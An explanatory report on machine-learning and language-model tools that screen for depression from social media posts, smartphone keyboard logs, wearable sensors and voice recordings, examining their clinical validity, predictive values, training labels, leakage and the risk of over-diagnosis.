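# AI depression screening from digital traces: clinical validity and the risk of over-diagnosis

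## Depression screening, digital traces and the measures of a test

Depression screening from digital traces uses machine-learning models to analyse the records left by everyday use of technology and estimate whether a person is depressed. Researchers began with public social media posts in the early 2010s and have since extended the method to phones and voice recordings. They hope to reach people whom doctors miss. Many people with depression never mention their mood at an appointment, but a phone produces data every day without anyone filling in a form.

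*Smartphones and Teen Depression* (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, 2026) reports that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could predict the emergence of depressed moods within days from text on teenagers' smartphones. The Columbia researchers are now developing an app that would use these predictions to nudge teenagers at risk toward more positive patterns of thought. If the finished app flags a 16-year-old who has never talked to anyone about her mood, she may have a depressive disorder, be heading for two bad days, or simply type the way some unhappy teenagers in the study typed.

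Other tools produce a verdict directly. *PAT* (2026), a method for detecting depression on social media, includes a prompt that tells a language model to find phrases in a user's posts that suggest symptoms, match them to clinical questionnaires, set aside passing exaggeration and conclude whether the user is depressed. The model uses only the posts. In slides on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company Kintsugi said its software for detecting depression from speech analyses 20 seconds of a patient's voice during a telehealth call and sends the clinician a signal, while remaining "invisible to the patient". Kintsugi has announced that it is closing its commercial business and releasing its core work as open source, so other developers may still use it.

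A positive screening result should indicate that a person is likely enough to have depression to justify an examination, and that the examination is likely to do more good than harm. The question for all of these tools is whether their flags meet that standard. Jay Gupta of the FDA, outlining how the agency evaluates digital mental-health diagnostics, named inaccurate outputs and misinterpretation among the risks.

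The traces themselves are of several kinds:

- text that people publish or send, such as posts, comments and messages
- text that software captures from the phone's keyboard in any app, including web searches and private notes
- sensor and usage records, such as location, step counts, sleep and time spent in apps
- voice recordings
- screenshots of whatever the person is looking at

### The disorder, the questionnaire and the interview

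Most of these tools target major depressive disorder, directly or loosely. The diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, the DSM, lists nine symptoms: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, restlessness or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death or suicide. A diagnosis requires at least five symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause marked distress or impairment, and the clinician must rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a medical illness or a past manic episode, which would suggest bipolar disorder. The Columbia models predict a depressed mood that appears within days, which is one of the nine symptoms and may not last two weeks.

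The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) has one question for each of the nine symptoms. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") through 1 ("several days") and 2 ("more than half the days") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more usually counts as positive. A shorter version, the PHQ-8, omits the question on suicidal thoughts and performs almost identically.

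A total of 10 does not establish the diagnosis, because someone who answers "several days" to eight questions and "more than half the days" to the ninth reaches 10 with only one frequent symptom. *Diagnostic utility of a one-item question to screen for depressive disorders* applies a stricter scoring rule, modelled on the DSM, to the same questionnaire: at least five answers of "more than half the days" or worse, including one of the first two questions. Everyone who meets that rule scores at least 10, but many people who score 10 do not meet it. Neither rule can distinguish major depressive disorder from the depressive phase of bipolar disorder, which requires a further interview. This is why Agarwal and Lang (2026), in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, insist that screening instruments pick out people who may need evaluation and are not diagnostic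 tests.

To find out how often the PHQ-9 errs, researchers compare it with a better way of deciding who is depressed, called the reference standard. For depression, this is a structured diagnostic interview. It can be semistructured, with a trained clinician who follows up on answers and uses judgement as in ordinary diagnosis, or fully structured, with a lay interviewer who reads out fixed questions and uses no judgement. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) is a brief, fully structured interview that its designers deliberately made over-inclusive.

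The apparent accuracy of a screening test depends on the interview it is compared with. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled individual data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. At the cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 caught 85% of the people whom semistructured interviews identified as depressed, 74% of those whom the MINI identified and 64% of those whom other fully structured interviews identified. The MINI and other fully structured interviews probably diagnose depression in many people who do not have it, and the PHQ-9 then appears to miss them. The measured accuracy of a digital tool therefore also depends on which interview was used. Kintsugi reports using the SCID-5, a semistructured interview.

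Most collections of posts include no diagnostic interviews, so their compilers use proxy labels in place of clinical diagnoses. A proxy label might be a user's own statement that a doctor has diagnosed them, membership of a depression forum, or an annotator's reading of the posts. Label noise is the disagreement between these labels and users' true condition.

### Screening, diagnosis, monitoring and surveillance

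The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's clinician summary of *Depression in Adults (update)* defines screening narrowly. Clinicians give an instrument such as a questionnaire to every adult who is not already reporting symptoms of depression, and use a cut-off score to decide what happens next. This includes adults at elevated risk but excludes people who have a diagnosis of depression or seek help for their symptoms.

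Including people who already have a diagnosis or are in treatment affects a test's measured accuracy, as well as whether its use counts as screening. When Negeri and colleagues restricted their data to people without a current mental health diagnosis or treatment, the share of non-depressed people who correctly screened negative on the PHQ-9 rose from 85% to 89%. A developer who tests a model on a mixture of psychiatric patients and healthy volunteers is not measuring screening performance.

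Diagnosis is a clinician's decision about one person, after an examination. Monitoring follows a patient whose diagnosis is already known, to see whether treatment is working or the illness is coming back. For example, *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* used digital traces to track adolescents during a therapy that encourages rewarding activity. Those who visited more places and spent less time at home were more active, both by their own report and by a language model's ratings of what they wrote. Distance from home was unrelated to either measure. Population surveillance estimates how common depression is in a whole group, as when *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* applies PHQ-9 cut-offs to a US national health survey.

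The same model can be acceptable for one of these purposes and unacceptable for another. A drop in the number of places a patient visits may be a useful prompt in therapy, where the therapist knows the patient, can compare this month with last month and can ask about the change. In a stranger, the same drop could be due to exams or a broken ankle. The Columbia app would be a monitoring tool if clinicians gave it to patients in treatment, but a screening tool if any teenager could run it on their phone. Kintsugi describes the voice signal in its slides as "a gentle cue for the clinician", but software that analysed every caller's voice and alerted the clinician above a fixed score would be a screening tool.

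### One table and its measures

The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) estimates what happens when clinicians screen 100 adults with the PHQ-9 at a cut-off of 10. It assumes a prevalence of 11%, so 11 of the 100 have major depression.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more (flagged) | 9 true positives | 13 false positives | 22 |
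| PHQ-9 below 10 (cleared) | 2 false negatives | 76 true negatives | 78 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 9 of 11, or 82%. The pooled figure is 85%, and the difference comes from rounding to whole people. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 76 of 89, or 85%. Calculating either one requires already knowing who is depressed.

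A doctor or a flagged patient does not know that, and needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it is 9 of 22, or 41%, so a positive PHQ-9 in this population is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the test classifies 85 of the 100 people correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a test that cleared everybody would classify 89 correctly. The 41% applies at a prevalence of 11%, and would be lower in a group where depression was rarer. Fanshawe, Power and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2018), call sensitivity and specificity measures of "technical accuracy" and predictive values measures of "clinical accuracy", because patients and clinicians act on predictive values.

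Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Many papers on social media report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, as their main result. F1 is 0.55 for this table and does not count the 76 true negatives.

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher on a test than a randomly chosen non-depressed person, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 11 × 89 = 979 such pairs. In 9 × 76 = 684 of them, the test flags the depressed person and clears the other. In 2 × 13 = 26 it does the reverse, and the remaining 269 are ties. The AUC of the flag alone is (684 + 134.5) / 979, or 0.84. The full scores from 0 to 27 break many of the ties, and Negeri and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.90 with them when semistructured interviews were the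 reference standard.

An AUC is not tied to a cut-off, so it cannot be used to work out how many people a tool will flag or how many of those flags will be wrong. The PHQ-9, with an AUC of 0.90, has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 53% at a cut-off of 5, and 52% and 96% at a cut-off of 15. Many digital tools also output a probability, so their calibration matters, meaning the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of depression turn out to have it.

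The table also explains why surveillance can tolerate errors that screening cannot. A survey that counted positive PHQ-9 results would report depression in 22% of these adults, twice the true figure. But a statistician who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.22 + 0.854 − 1) / (0.818 + 0.854 − 1) = 0.11

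The correction assumes that the test performs in the survey as it did in the studies that measured it. It fixes the count but cannot identify which 13 of the 22 flagged people were flagged wrongly.

Over-diagnosis is a diagnosis that meets the criteria but brings the person no net benefit. Here it could occur only among the 9 true positives, for instance in someone with a mild episode that would soon have passed without treatment. If a clinician examined one of the 13 false positives and wrongly confirmed depression, that would be a misdiagnosis.

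### The ladder of evidence

Evidence for a screening test builds up in stages, and a test that passes one can fail the next.

| Stage | What counts as passing |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The tool gives nearly the same result for the same person when the person's condition has not changed. |
| Construct validity | The score follows depression itself and not something nearby, such as loneliness, slang or a habit of writing about feelings. |
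| Accuracy against a reference standard | In the kind of people the tool is meant for, its results agree with a diagnostic interview closely enough for the intended use. |
| External validation | The finished model keeps its accuracy and calibration on people, places or platforms that played no part in building it. |
| Clinical utility | People whom clinicians screen with the tool end up better off than similar people who receive the same care without it. |

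Many studies have taken the PHQ-9 through the early stages of evaluation. Zuithoff, Vergouwe and colleagues (2010), in *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for detection of major depressive disorder*, examined its reliability, construct validity and accuracy together in 1,338 patients from the waiting rooms of seven Dutch general practices. They recruited patients regardless of why they had come, which is close to how screening would work, though their reference standard was a fully structured interview.

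Construct validity is harder to establish for digital traces, because people did not write the text in answer to questions about symptoms. A study of suicide-related language, a related problem, illustrates the difficulty. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, built a word list suited to teenage slang and applied it to what adolescents at elevated risk of suicide typed on their phones. Trained staff then read all 8,247 entries that the list flagged in one group. Only 53% concerned suicide. Of those, an estimated 14.5% expressed genuine, current, first-person suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while 20.2% were jokes or hyperbole. The list performed very well on specificity, at above 98%, and adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour triggered it more often, but a single flag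 was weak evidence of what the writer meant.

A model that performs well when first tested can fail external validation. One model for predicting early-onset pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had an AUC of 0.83 in its original study. When Al-Rubaie and colleagues applied it to 4,510 women from three other trials, the AUC fell to 0.55, barely above chance. Only 25 of the women developed the condition, so this estimate is imprecise, but even the upper limit of its confidence interval (0.68) is well below 0.83.

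Evidence for the clinical utility of the PHQ-9 and related questionnaires is weak. Only three randomised trials have isolated the effect of screening for depression, in Chinese mothers after childbirth, British adults with osteoarthritis and American patients with recent acute coronary syndromes, and they found little or no benefit. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommends against questionnaire screening of adults largely for this reason, although its US counterpart recommends it. The trials offer limited support for either position. In the coronary trial, which used the PHQ-8, only 7% of participants screened positive, and Negeri and colleagues note that this left fewer than 40 such patients in each intervention group.

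## How posts, phone records and voices are turned into a depression score

The PHQ-9 questionnaire scores depression by adding up people's answers to questions about their symptoms. Digital traces contain no such answers, so developers have to compute a score from what a phone or platform recorded. Most developers collect the trace, divide it into time windows and summarise each window as a set of measurements. They then train a model on people whose condition they have already labelled, and flag anyone whose score passes a cut-off. Some newer tools skip the training and use a large language model to produce a rating.

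### From a trace to a flag

Ines, a hypothetical 29-year-old nurse, has installed a screening app. The app records what she types, counts the places she visits, tracks her sleep through a wristband and prompts her to record a short spoken diary each week.

In *Smartphone language and resting‐state EEG indicators of self‐focused attention*, a study of adolescents, a keyboard logger recorded what participants typed in every app, along with the time and the app in use. A script then joined the keystrokes into words and messages, starting a new message after a long pause or a change of app. The researchers removed web addresses and mentions of other users, shortened stretched words such as "YAYYYY" and discarded the 0.3% of messages not in English.

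Such a record may hold only one side of each conversation. In *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection predicts depressive symptoms and daily mood*, another study of adolescents, the logging app stored only what the phone's owner typed, and researchers could not tell who would receive it. This protects other people's privacy but removes context. If Ines types "I can't take this any more" in reply to a message about a neighbour's drilling, the app stores her words but not the message she was answering.

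The developer next decides how long a period each observation should cover. Two weeks is a natural choice because the PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a 2025 review, describes a model that used call logs, text-message records and location from the 14 days before each PHQ-9. A shorter period can reveal a sudden change but contains less data, while a longer one may average two bad weeks with a good month.

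Researchers also need a rule for handling gaps in the record. Rykov, Thach and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Biomarkers for Depression Screening With Wearable Devices*, kept only days with at least 20 hours of complete recording, and only people with at least ten such days. Rules like this can exclude a disproportionate share of depressed people. Douglas, Congdon and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing*, followed 4,539 people for up to a year through their iPhones and Apple Watches. About 80% of those with the lowest depression scores at screening completed the study, compared with 62% of those with the highest.

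Each window then becomes a list of numbers called features. Real tools use dozens or thousands, but four are enough to show the arithmetic for Ines with a standard method called logistic regression. For each feature, the model calculates how far she is from the average participant, in standard deviations (the typical spread between people), and multiplies that distance by a weight.

| Feature over 14 days | Ines | Average (standard deviation) | Distance from average | Weight | Contribution |
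|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of typed words that are "I", "me" or "my" | 9.0% | 6.6% (2.0) | +1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Places visited per day | 2.0 | 3.5 (1.25) | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.60 |
| Day-to-day variation in the midpoint of sleep | 3.0 hours | 1.0 hour (0.8) | +2.5 | 0.6 | 1.50 |
| Share of the spoken diary taken up by pauses | 30% | 25% (5) | +1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | | | 2.90 |

The model adds a constant, here −2.0, which brings the sum *s* to 0.90. It then converts *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s), which gives Ines 0.71. Someone average on all four features would get 0.12. The app flags everyone at 0.5 or above, including Ines.

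More than half of Ines's total comes from sleep. She worked two night shifts in the second week and slept from 7:30 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. after each. If her sleep had been as regular as the average participant's, her score would have been 0.35 and the app would not have flagged her. The model has no feature for shift work, so a clinician would receive the same flag for Ines as for a patient with insomnia.

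To set the weights and the constant, the developer trains the model on people who already have a label, which may be an interview diagnosis, a questionnaire score or a weaker stand-in. A program adjusts the weights and the constant until the predicted probabilities fit those labels as closely as possible. Developers commonly estimate accuracy with cross-validation. They divide the participants into, for example, five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test group once. All of one person's windows have to stay in the same group, because otherwise the model may do well by recognising Ines's vocabulary or voice from the training data, without having learned anything about depression.

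### Text

Depression may change what people write. People who are depressed may write more about low mood and hopelessness, and those who brood on their failings may refer to themselves more. Bereavement, a break-up, physical illness or a habit of confiding in friends can have the same effect. So can therapy, which encourages people to write about their feelings.

The oldest method counts words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used program, reports what share of a text falls into preset categories such as pronouns or sad words. *Adolescent Social Communication Through Smartphones* analyzed 22,152 messages that 30 adolescents sent over a month and linked lower daily mood to more self-focused language and to language closer to the present moment. Anyone can check why a word-count score rose, but counting ignores context. The word list in *A transparent four-feature speech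 model for depression screening* includes "useless", and a count of that word would treat "I'm useless" and "this charger is useless" alike.

In an early study, *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) recruited 683 patients at a US emergency department who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Of these patients, 114 had a recorded diagnosis of depression. Using only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis, a model separated them from the other patients with an AUC of 0.69, or 0.72 when it used only the last six months of those posts. References to sadness, loneliness and hostility, and more frequent use of "I", helped to identify the patients with depression. The posts therefore contained some information about later diagnoses, but the model's AUC was well below the 0.90 that the PHQ-9 reaches against semistructured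 interviews, although the two figures rest on different reference standards.

Embeddings have since replaced word counts in much of this research. A transformer is a neural network that processes each word using the words around it. It can convert a sentence or message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "I can't see the point of getting up" and "mornings feel pointless" end up close together even though they share almost no words. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on these numbers. The four-feature speech model uses an embedding network with 22 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Embeddings usually improve accuracy, but the individual numbers have no meaning that a clinician could check.

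The newest approach is to give a large language model the text and instructions, such as to rate each symptom from 0 to 3. The developer doesn't have to train anything, and the model can generate explanations for its ratings. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a 2026 review, summarises a direct comparison by Lho and colleagues, who used sentences that hospital patients had completed as part of a psychological test. A language model with instructions alone detected depression with an AUC of 0.72, and adding a few worked examples raised this to 0.75. A classifier trained on embeddings of the text reached 0.84. Current language models may have narrowed that gap. Unlike a week of ordinary messages, the sentence test also invites people to describe themselves.

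Prompted ratings and word counts can also give different results for the same text. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compared the two on daily writing, using a correlation where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. They agreed closely on references to other people (0.79), moderately on sadness (0.48) and barely on anxiety (0.08). Two tools that both list "anxiety" among their features may therefore be measuring different things.

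Hur and colleagues tested whether ratings of people's writing could predict changes in their depression symptoms. According to Psychiatric News (2024), 467 people answered open questions about topics such as energy and mood, worded to avoid a negative slant. They completed the PHQ-9 the day before writing and again three weeks later. Another 470 people, LIWC and ChatGPT rated how positive or negative the answers were. The ratings by people and by ChatGPT predicted how symptoms changed over the three weeks, but the LIWC scores did not. This is good evidence that a language model can pick up something in a text that word counts miss. However, the questions covered the same topics as the PHQ-9, so the answers were closer to interview responses than to digital traces.

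In 2026 work, Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports that language models applied to unprompted text from teenagers' smartphones predicted depressed moods within days better than older algorithms did. Isaac Treves, who led the study, said that an app could deliver "just-in-time interventions to teens to prevent depressive episodes". But a depressed mood may follow a quarrel or a bad exam result and pass within two days, far short of a depressive episode. An app could therefore predict low moods very well and still be poor at identifying which teenagers are becoming ill. *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection* treats daily mood and depressive symptoms as separate outcomes. Each day at noon, adolescents in the study rated how they had been feeling over the last day on a scale from 0 to 100.

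### Phones and wearables

Several symptoms of depression are physical or behavioural, so sensors could pick them up without any text. Someone who has lost interest in things may visit fewer places. Fatigue and slowing may reduce the step count, and disturbed sleep may show in a wristband's record. Screen use could change in either direction, with fewer calls and messages as a person withdraws or more hours on the phone during sleepless nights. Ren, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, observe that researchers had yet to bring together which features of device use go with which aspects of depression. (Digital phenotyping is the field's name for inferring health from digital traces.)

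Other causes are easy to find. A newborn baby, a heatwave, Ramadan or a new remote job can each change movement and sleep. For that reason many researchers look at the regularity of a person's days as well as the total amount of activity. One measure, interdaily stability, compares an average day with the whole record:

interdaily stability = variance of the average 24-hour profile / variance of all the hourly values

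The result is 1 if a person does exactly the same thing at the same hour every day, because the two variances are then equal. It is close to 0 if activity has no daily pattern, because the average profile is then nearly flat. Ines's night shifts would lower the result sharply.

Rykov and colleagues tested such measures in 267 full-time employees of a Singapore university, most of them graduates in their twenties and thirties. They wore a Fitbit for 14 days and completed the PHQ-9 at the start and end. Participants with higher scores had less regular weekday rhythms and fewer bursts of walking, and their heart rate varied more between two and six in the morning. These associations held after the researchers adjusted for age, drinking, smoking and loneliness.

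In the whole sample, the features had only a limited ability to detect depression. The model reached 80% accuracy (82% sensitivity, 78% specificity) only when the researchers compared depressed participants with an equal number who had few or no symptoms. That comparison leaves out everyone in between, such as an employee who sleeps badly and feels flat several days a week. A screening programme would have to assess these people too, and they are the hardest to classify. The researchers also selected the features from associations in the same sample, which tends to inflate accuracy in cross-validation.

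*Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study* reports a better result, an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 79% in 282 people from clinical and non-clinical groups who wore Garmin devices. The strongest signals were the lowest heart rate while awake, the variability of sleep duration and the highest step count. However, enrolment site was also a strong predictor. When one site recruits more depressed people than another, a model can score well by using site differences, which doesn't help it assess a new user from neither site. The Garmin features did add some accuracy beyond the site. Physical fitness and common heart medicines also change the lowest heart rate, which makes it harder to interpret as a sign of depression.

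A much larger study, with 4,539 participants, has not settled the question either. Douglas and colleagues report recruitment, retention and changes in symptoms over the year, but leave the link between sensor data and depression to later analyses. They write that the usefulness of digital phenotyping "has not yet been convincingly demonstrated", partly because earlier studies were small, short and demographically narrow.

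### Voice

Clinicians have long noticed that some depressed patients speak slowly, pause for longer and sound flat. Slowing is one of the nine diagnostic symptoms, and fatigue and low mood could reduce the range of a person's pitch. Software can measure speed, pauses and pitch from a recording without knowing what the speaker said. But people also pause when they do not know what to say to a phone, and a head cold, alcohol, a poor night's sleep, Parkinson's disease, speaking a second language or a noisy kitchen can alter the same measurements.

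The words in a recording may matter more than the sound. Emden, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*. They collected 3,151 weekly voice diaries from 284 German-speaking adults, 128 with major depressive disorder and 156 healthy. Each diary answered the question "How did you feel last week?" The label was the participant's score on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), a self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, completed within seven days of the recording. In cross-validation, the researchers kept all of a person's diaries in the same group.

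They judged each model by its average error in BDI points and by R², the share of the variation in scores that the model accounts for. A model with an R² of 0 does no better than giving everyone the average score, and one with a negative R² does worse.

| What the model used | Average error (BDI points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts a typical score) | 6.24 | −0.01 |
| Simple word and timing measures | 5.83 | −0.09 |
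| Best model of the sound alone | 5.54 | 0.06 |
| Embeddings of the transcript | 4.65 | 0.34 |
| Two transcript embeddings combined | 4.37 | 0.41 |

People's words predicted their scores far better than the sound of their voices, and adding the sound to the words barely improved the predictions. These results come from a single study whose participants spoke into their own phones in ordinary surroundings. Acoustic measures may do better in a quiet laboratory, where much of the earlier research took place, but a screening tool would have to work in everyday conditions.

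Even the words gave only a rough estimate of any one person's score. For the best single model, 95% of actual scores lay between about 12 points below and 13 points above the prediction. A predicted score of 14, the bottom of the "mild" range, could therefore mean an actual score anywhere from 2 (minimal symptoms) to 27 (moderate depression). The model also tended to underestimate the most severe cases. It separated patients from healthy participants with an AUC of 0.77.

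Part of the signal may come from people's circumstances. When the researchers grouped the diaries by theme, those about distress and care had the highest average BDI score, at 12.9. In these diaries people mentioned psychiatrists, clinics and changes to their medication. A model could learn to link such words with high scores, which would help it recognise patients already in treatment but not the undiagnosed people screening is meant to find. Diaries about teaching and school administration had the lowest average, 2.0, but only 45 people recorded them. A model that learned this pattern would give a depressed teacher too low a score.

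Emden and colleagues built a separate model for each person who had recorded at least ten diaries, to test whether the recordings could show when that person was getting worse. The models were close to chance at detecting a rise of three or five BDI points and only modestly better for a rise of seven. The recordings could partly distinguish people who are generally depressed from people who are generally well, but they were little help in telling whether a given person was worse this month than last, which is what matters when monitoring a patient in treatment.

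### Current diagnosis, current score, future episode

Studies of all these traces describe themselves as "detecting" or "predicting" depression, and the words cover at least three targets.

- **Current diagnosis.** The model estimates whether the person has major depressive disorder now. Emden and colleagues' classifier, which separated diagnosed patients from healthy participants, had this target.
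- **Current symptom score.** The model estimates what the person would score on a questionnaire now. Rykov and colleagues' model did this for the PHQ-9, and Emden and colleagues' main models did it for the BDI.
- **Future episode.** The model estimates whether a person who may be well today will become depressed. *Smartphone language and resting-state EEG indicators* links self-focused language to the later risk of major depressive disorder.

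*A child's language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026), a release from the US National Institutes of Health, describes models that predicted disorders up to six years ahead from the way children talked about stressful events in research interviews. The finding would need a new test before it could be applied to speech recorded by phones.

Some studies are hard to class as either detection or forecasting. Eichstaedt and colleagues predicted the first depression diagnosis in a medical record from earlier posts, but a doctor may record depression months or years after it begins, so many of these patients could already have been ill when they wrote the posts. The Columbia models do forecast, but they predict mood, and only over days. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish detecting a present state from forecasting a later one in *A Comparative Study of Traditional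 Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language*, which uses smartphone sensor data. They found that adapting models to the individual user substantially improved forecasts of severe states, which suggests that forecasts for a new user would be weaker.

Forecasting depression also requires a stricter comparison than detecting it. Symptoms persist, so today's PHQ-9 score is a good predictor of the score in three weeks, and a model that forecasts the later score may only be estimating the current one. Hur and colleagues addressed this by measuring symptoms twice and predicting the change.

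Scores nonetheless change a lot over longer periods. Douglas and colleagues gave their participants the PHQ-8 every two weeks for a year. At least once during that time, 39% of those who began below 10 rose by at least five points to above 10, and 89% of those who began at 10 or more dropped by at least five points to below 10. A label from a single questionnaire can therefore be out of date within months, and even a model that matches it perfectly may be estimating a temporary state.

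The app would show Ines 0.71 whichever labels the developer used to train it, but the meaning of the number depends on those labels. If they were interview diagnoses, 0.71 is an estimate that she has major depressive disorder, and she needs an examination soon. If they were PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more, it is an estimate that she would score at least 10 today, and she could fill in the questionnaire in a few minutes. If they recorded who became depressed over the following year, she may have no symptoms, and an examination that found nothing wrong now would not show that the forecast was mistaken.

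## Where the training labels come from and what they measure

The 0.71 that the app shows Ines estimates whatever its training labels recorded. Few developers can pay for thousands of diagnostic interviews, so most use cheaper labels. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018, about half of them on depression. The labels came from human annotators in 27 studies, membership of a community or network in 25, users' own statements in 17, questionnaires in 14 and diagnosis codes from medical records in one. In 33 studies the researchers accepted their first proxy without checking it further.

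The table ranks the main sources from weakest to strongest.

| Source of the label | Wrongly included | Missed | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining or following a mental-health community | Relatives, students, people who have recovered | People who never look for such a community | Interest in the subject |
| A matched phrase, such as "I was diagnosed with depression" | People whose episode ended years ago, jokers | People without a diagnosis, people who keep it private | Willingness to announce a diagnosis |
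| Annotators reading posts | People venting, exaggerating or describing someone else | People who never write about their symptoms | How depressed the writing seems to a reader |
| Self-report questionnaire | People with symptoms from illness, grief or exhaustion | People who play down their symptoms | Recent symptoms, by the person's own account |
| Diagnosis code in a medical record | Patients with milder or passing distress | People who never see a doctor, or whose doctor overlooks the illness | A doctor's recorded judgement |
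| Structured diagnostic interview | Borderline cases, especially in fully structured interviews | People who conceal symptoms from the interviewer | Whether the answers meet the diagnostic criteria |

### Communities and diagnosis statements

Researchers can quickly collect thousands of positive cases by labeling everyone who posts in an online depression forum as depressed. The label would also apply to someone asking how to help a depressed brother. Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, examined 170 posts from a Reddit forum for people seeking help with depression. In 18 of them, the writer described another person's symptoms.

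Phrase matching is a stricter method, in which software searches for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". In many studies a person then checks that each statement is genuine, which can remove jokes and quotations but cannot establish that the writer is still ill. *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data* (Reece, Reagan and colleagues, 2017) reported on 147 people recruited online who said they had a clinical diagnosis of depression and shared their tweets. On the CES-D, a depression questionnaire, 42 of them (29%) scored below the cut-off for current depression. People who announce a diagnosis in public may differ from these volunteers, but phrase matching has no safeguard against labelling people as depressed when their current symptoms fall below the cut-off.

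Many of the people whom phrase matching misses also end up in the comparison group. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that 23 of the 75 studies drew their controls at random from the platform and 22 used people who had not disclosed a disorder. Mikkelsen, Coggon and colleagues (2021) report in *Are depressive disorders caused by psychosocial stressors at work?* that about 6% of people in Western Europe and North America have a depressive episode in any year, and that fewer than half of people with an episode seek health care for it. If social media users resemble the general population, 1,000 random controls would include about 60 people with an episode in the past year, and more than 30 of them would have had no care for it. The dataset would label these untreated people healthy, although they are the people screening is meant to find.

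### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the label that the tool will not have in real use. Labelling by phrase matching is prone to this. For example, a developer might label as depressed everyone who has posted "I was diagnosed with depression" and use people who have not as controls. If that sentence stays in the text, a model can separate the two groups perfectly by finding it. Deleting it does not solve the problem, because the same people also write about the side effects of their tablets and the waiting list for therapy. The model then learns to recognise people who talk about having a diagnosis, but the undiagnosed people whom screening is meant to reach do not write such posts.

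In *WPG-MoE*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset of posts from 3,711 users of the Chinese platform Weibo whom its compilers had labelled depressed. The compilers had also marked which users had disclosed their condition, but this marker was unreliable. After a manual review, the researchers moved 399 of the 2,277 users marked as not disclosing (17.5%) into the disclosing group, and 16 users the other way. A developer who had relied on the original marker to remove disclosing users would have left those 399 in the data.

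After the corrections, 49% of the depressed users had disclosed their condition. Suppose 2% of controls also mention a diagnosis or treatment of their own. A rule that looked only for such mentions would have a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 98%, which gives an AUC of 0.735 without using any symptoms. Its sensitivity would be close to zero among people who have never had a diagnosis.

Li and colleagues also had annotators sort 360 depressed users from three datasets by the kind of evidence in their posts, then tested six existing detectors on each group. The detectors did better on users who disclosed a diagnosis or treatment, and on users who described symptoms repeatedly over time, than on users whose only evidence was a few intense posts. The result for repeated symptoms suggests that the detectors were probably not relying on disclosure alone.

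Leakage can occur even with a stronger label. Reece and colleagues examined a Twitter model by De Choudhury and colleagues that they regarded as the best of its time. Its significant predictors included "diagnosis", "antidepressants", "psychotherapy" and "hospitalization", and drug names such as maprotiline and nefazodone. De Choudhury's team had chosen its depressed participants with two questionnaires rather than a matched phrase, but had not accounted for when each person was first diagnosed, so the training data probably included tweets from people already in treatment. Reece and colleagues also suggested that people who come to identify with a diagnosis may present themselves differently online, in which case the model would partly be measuring how people choose to present themselves.

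Researchers have tried two main remedies. In *Depression Symptoms Modelling from Social Media Text*, Farruque, Goebel and colleagues (2022) deleted every tweet that contained "diagnosed" or "diagnosis", which removes the selecting phrase but leaves drug names and mentions of therapists. Reece and colleagues used only tweets from before each person's first diagnosis, as Eichstaedt and colleagues later did with Facebook posts. This remedy is stronger because it removes most talk of treatment, whatever words people use. However, participants who could not remember their diagnosis date estimated it, and people often suspect that they are depressed, and write about it, well before a doctor confirms it.

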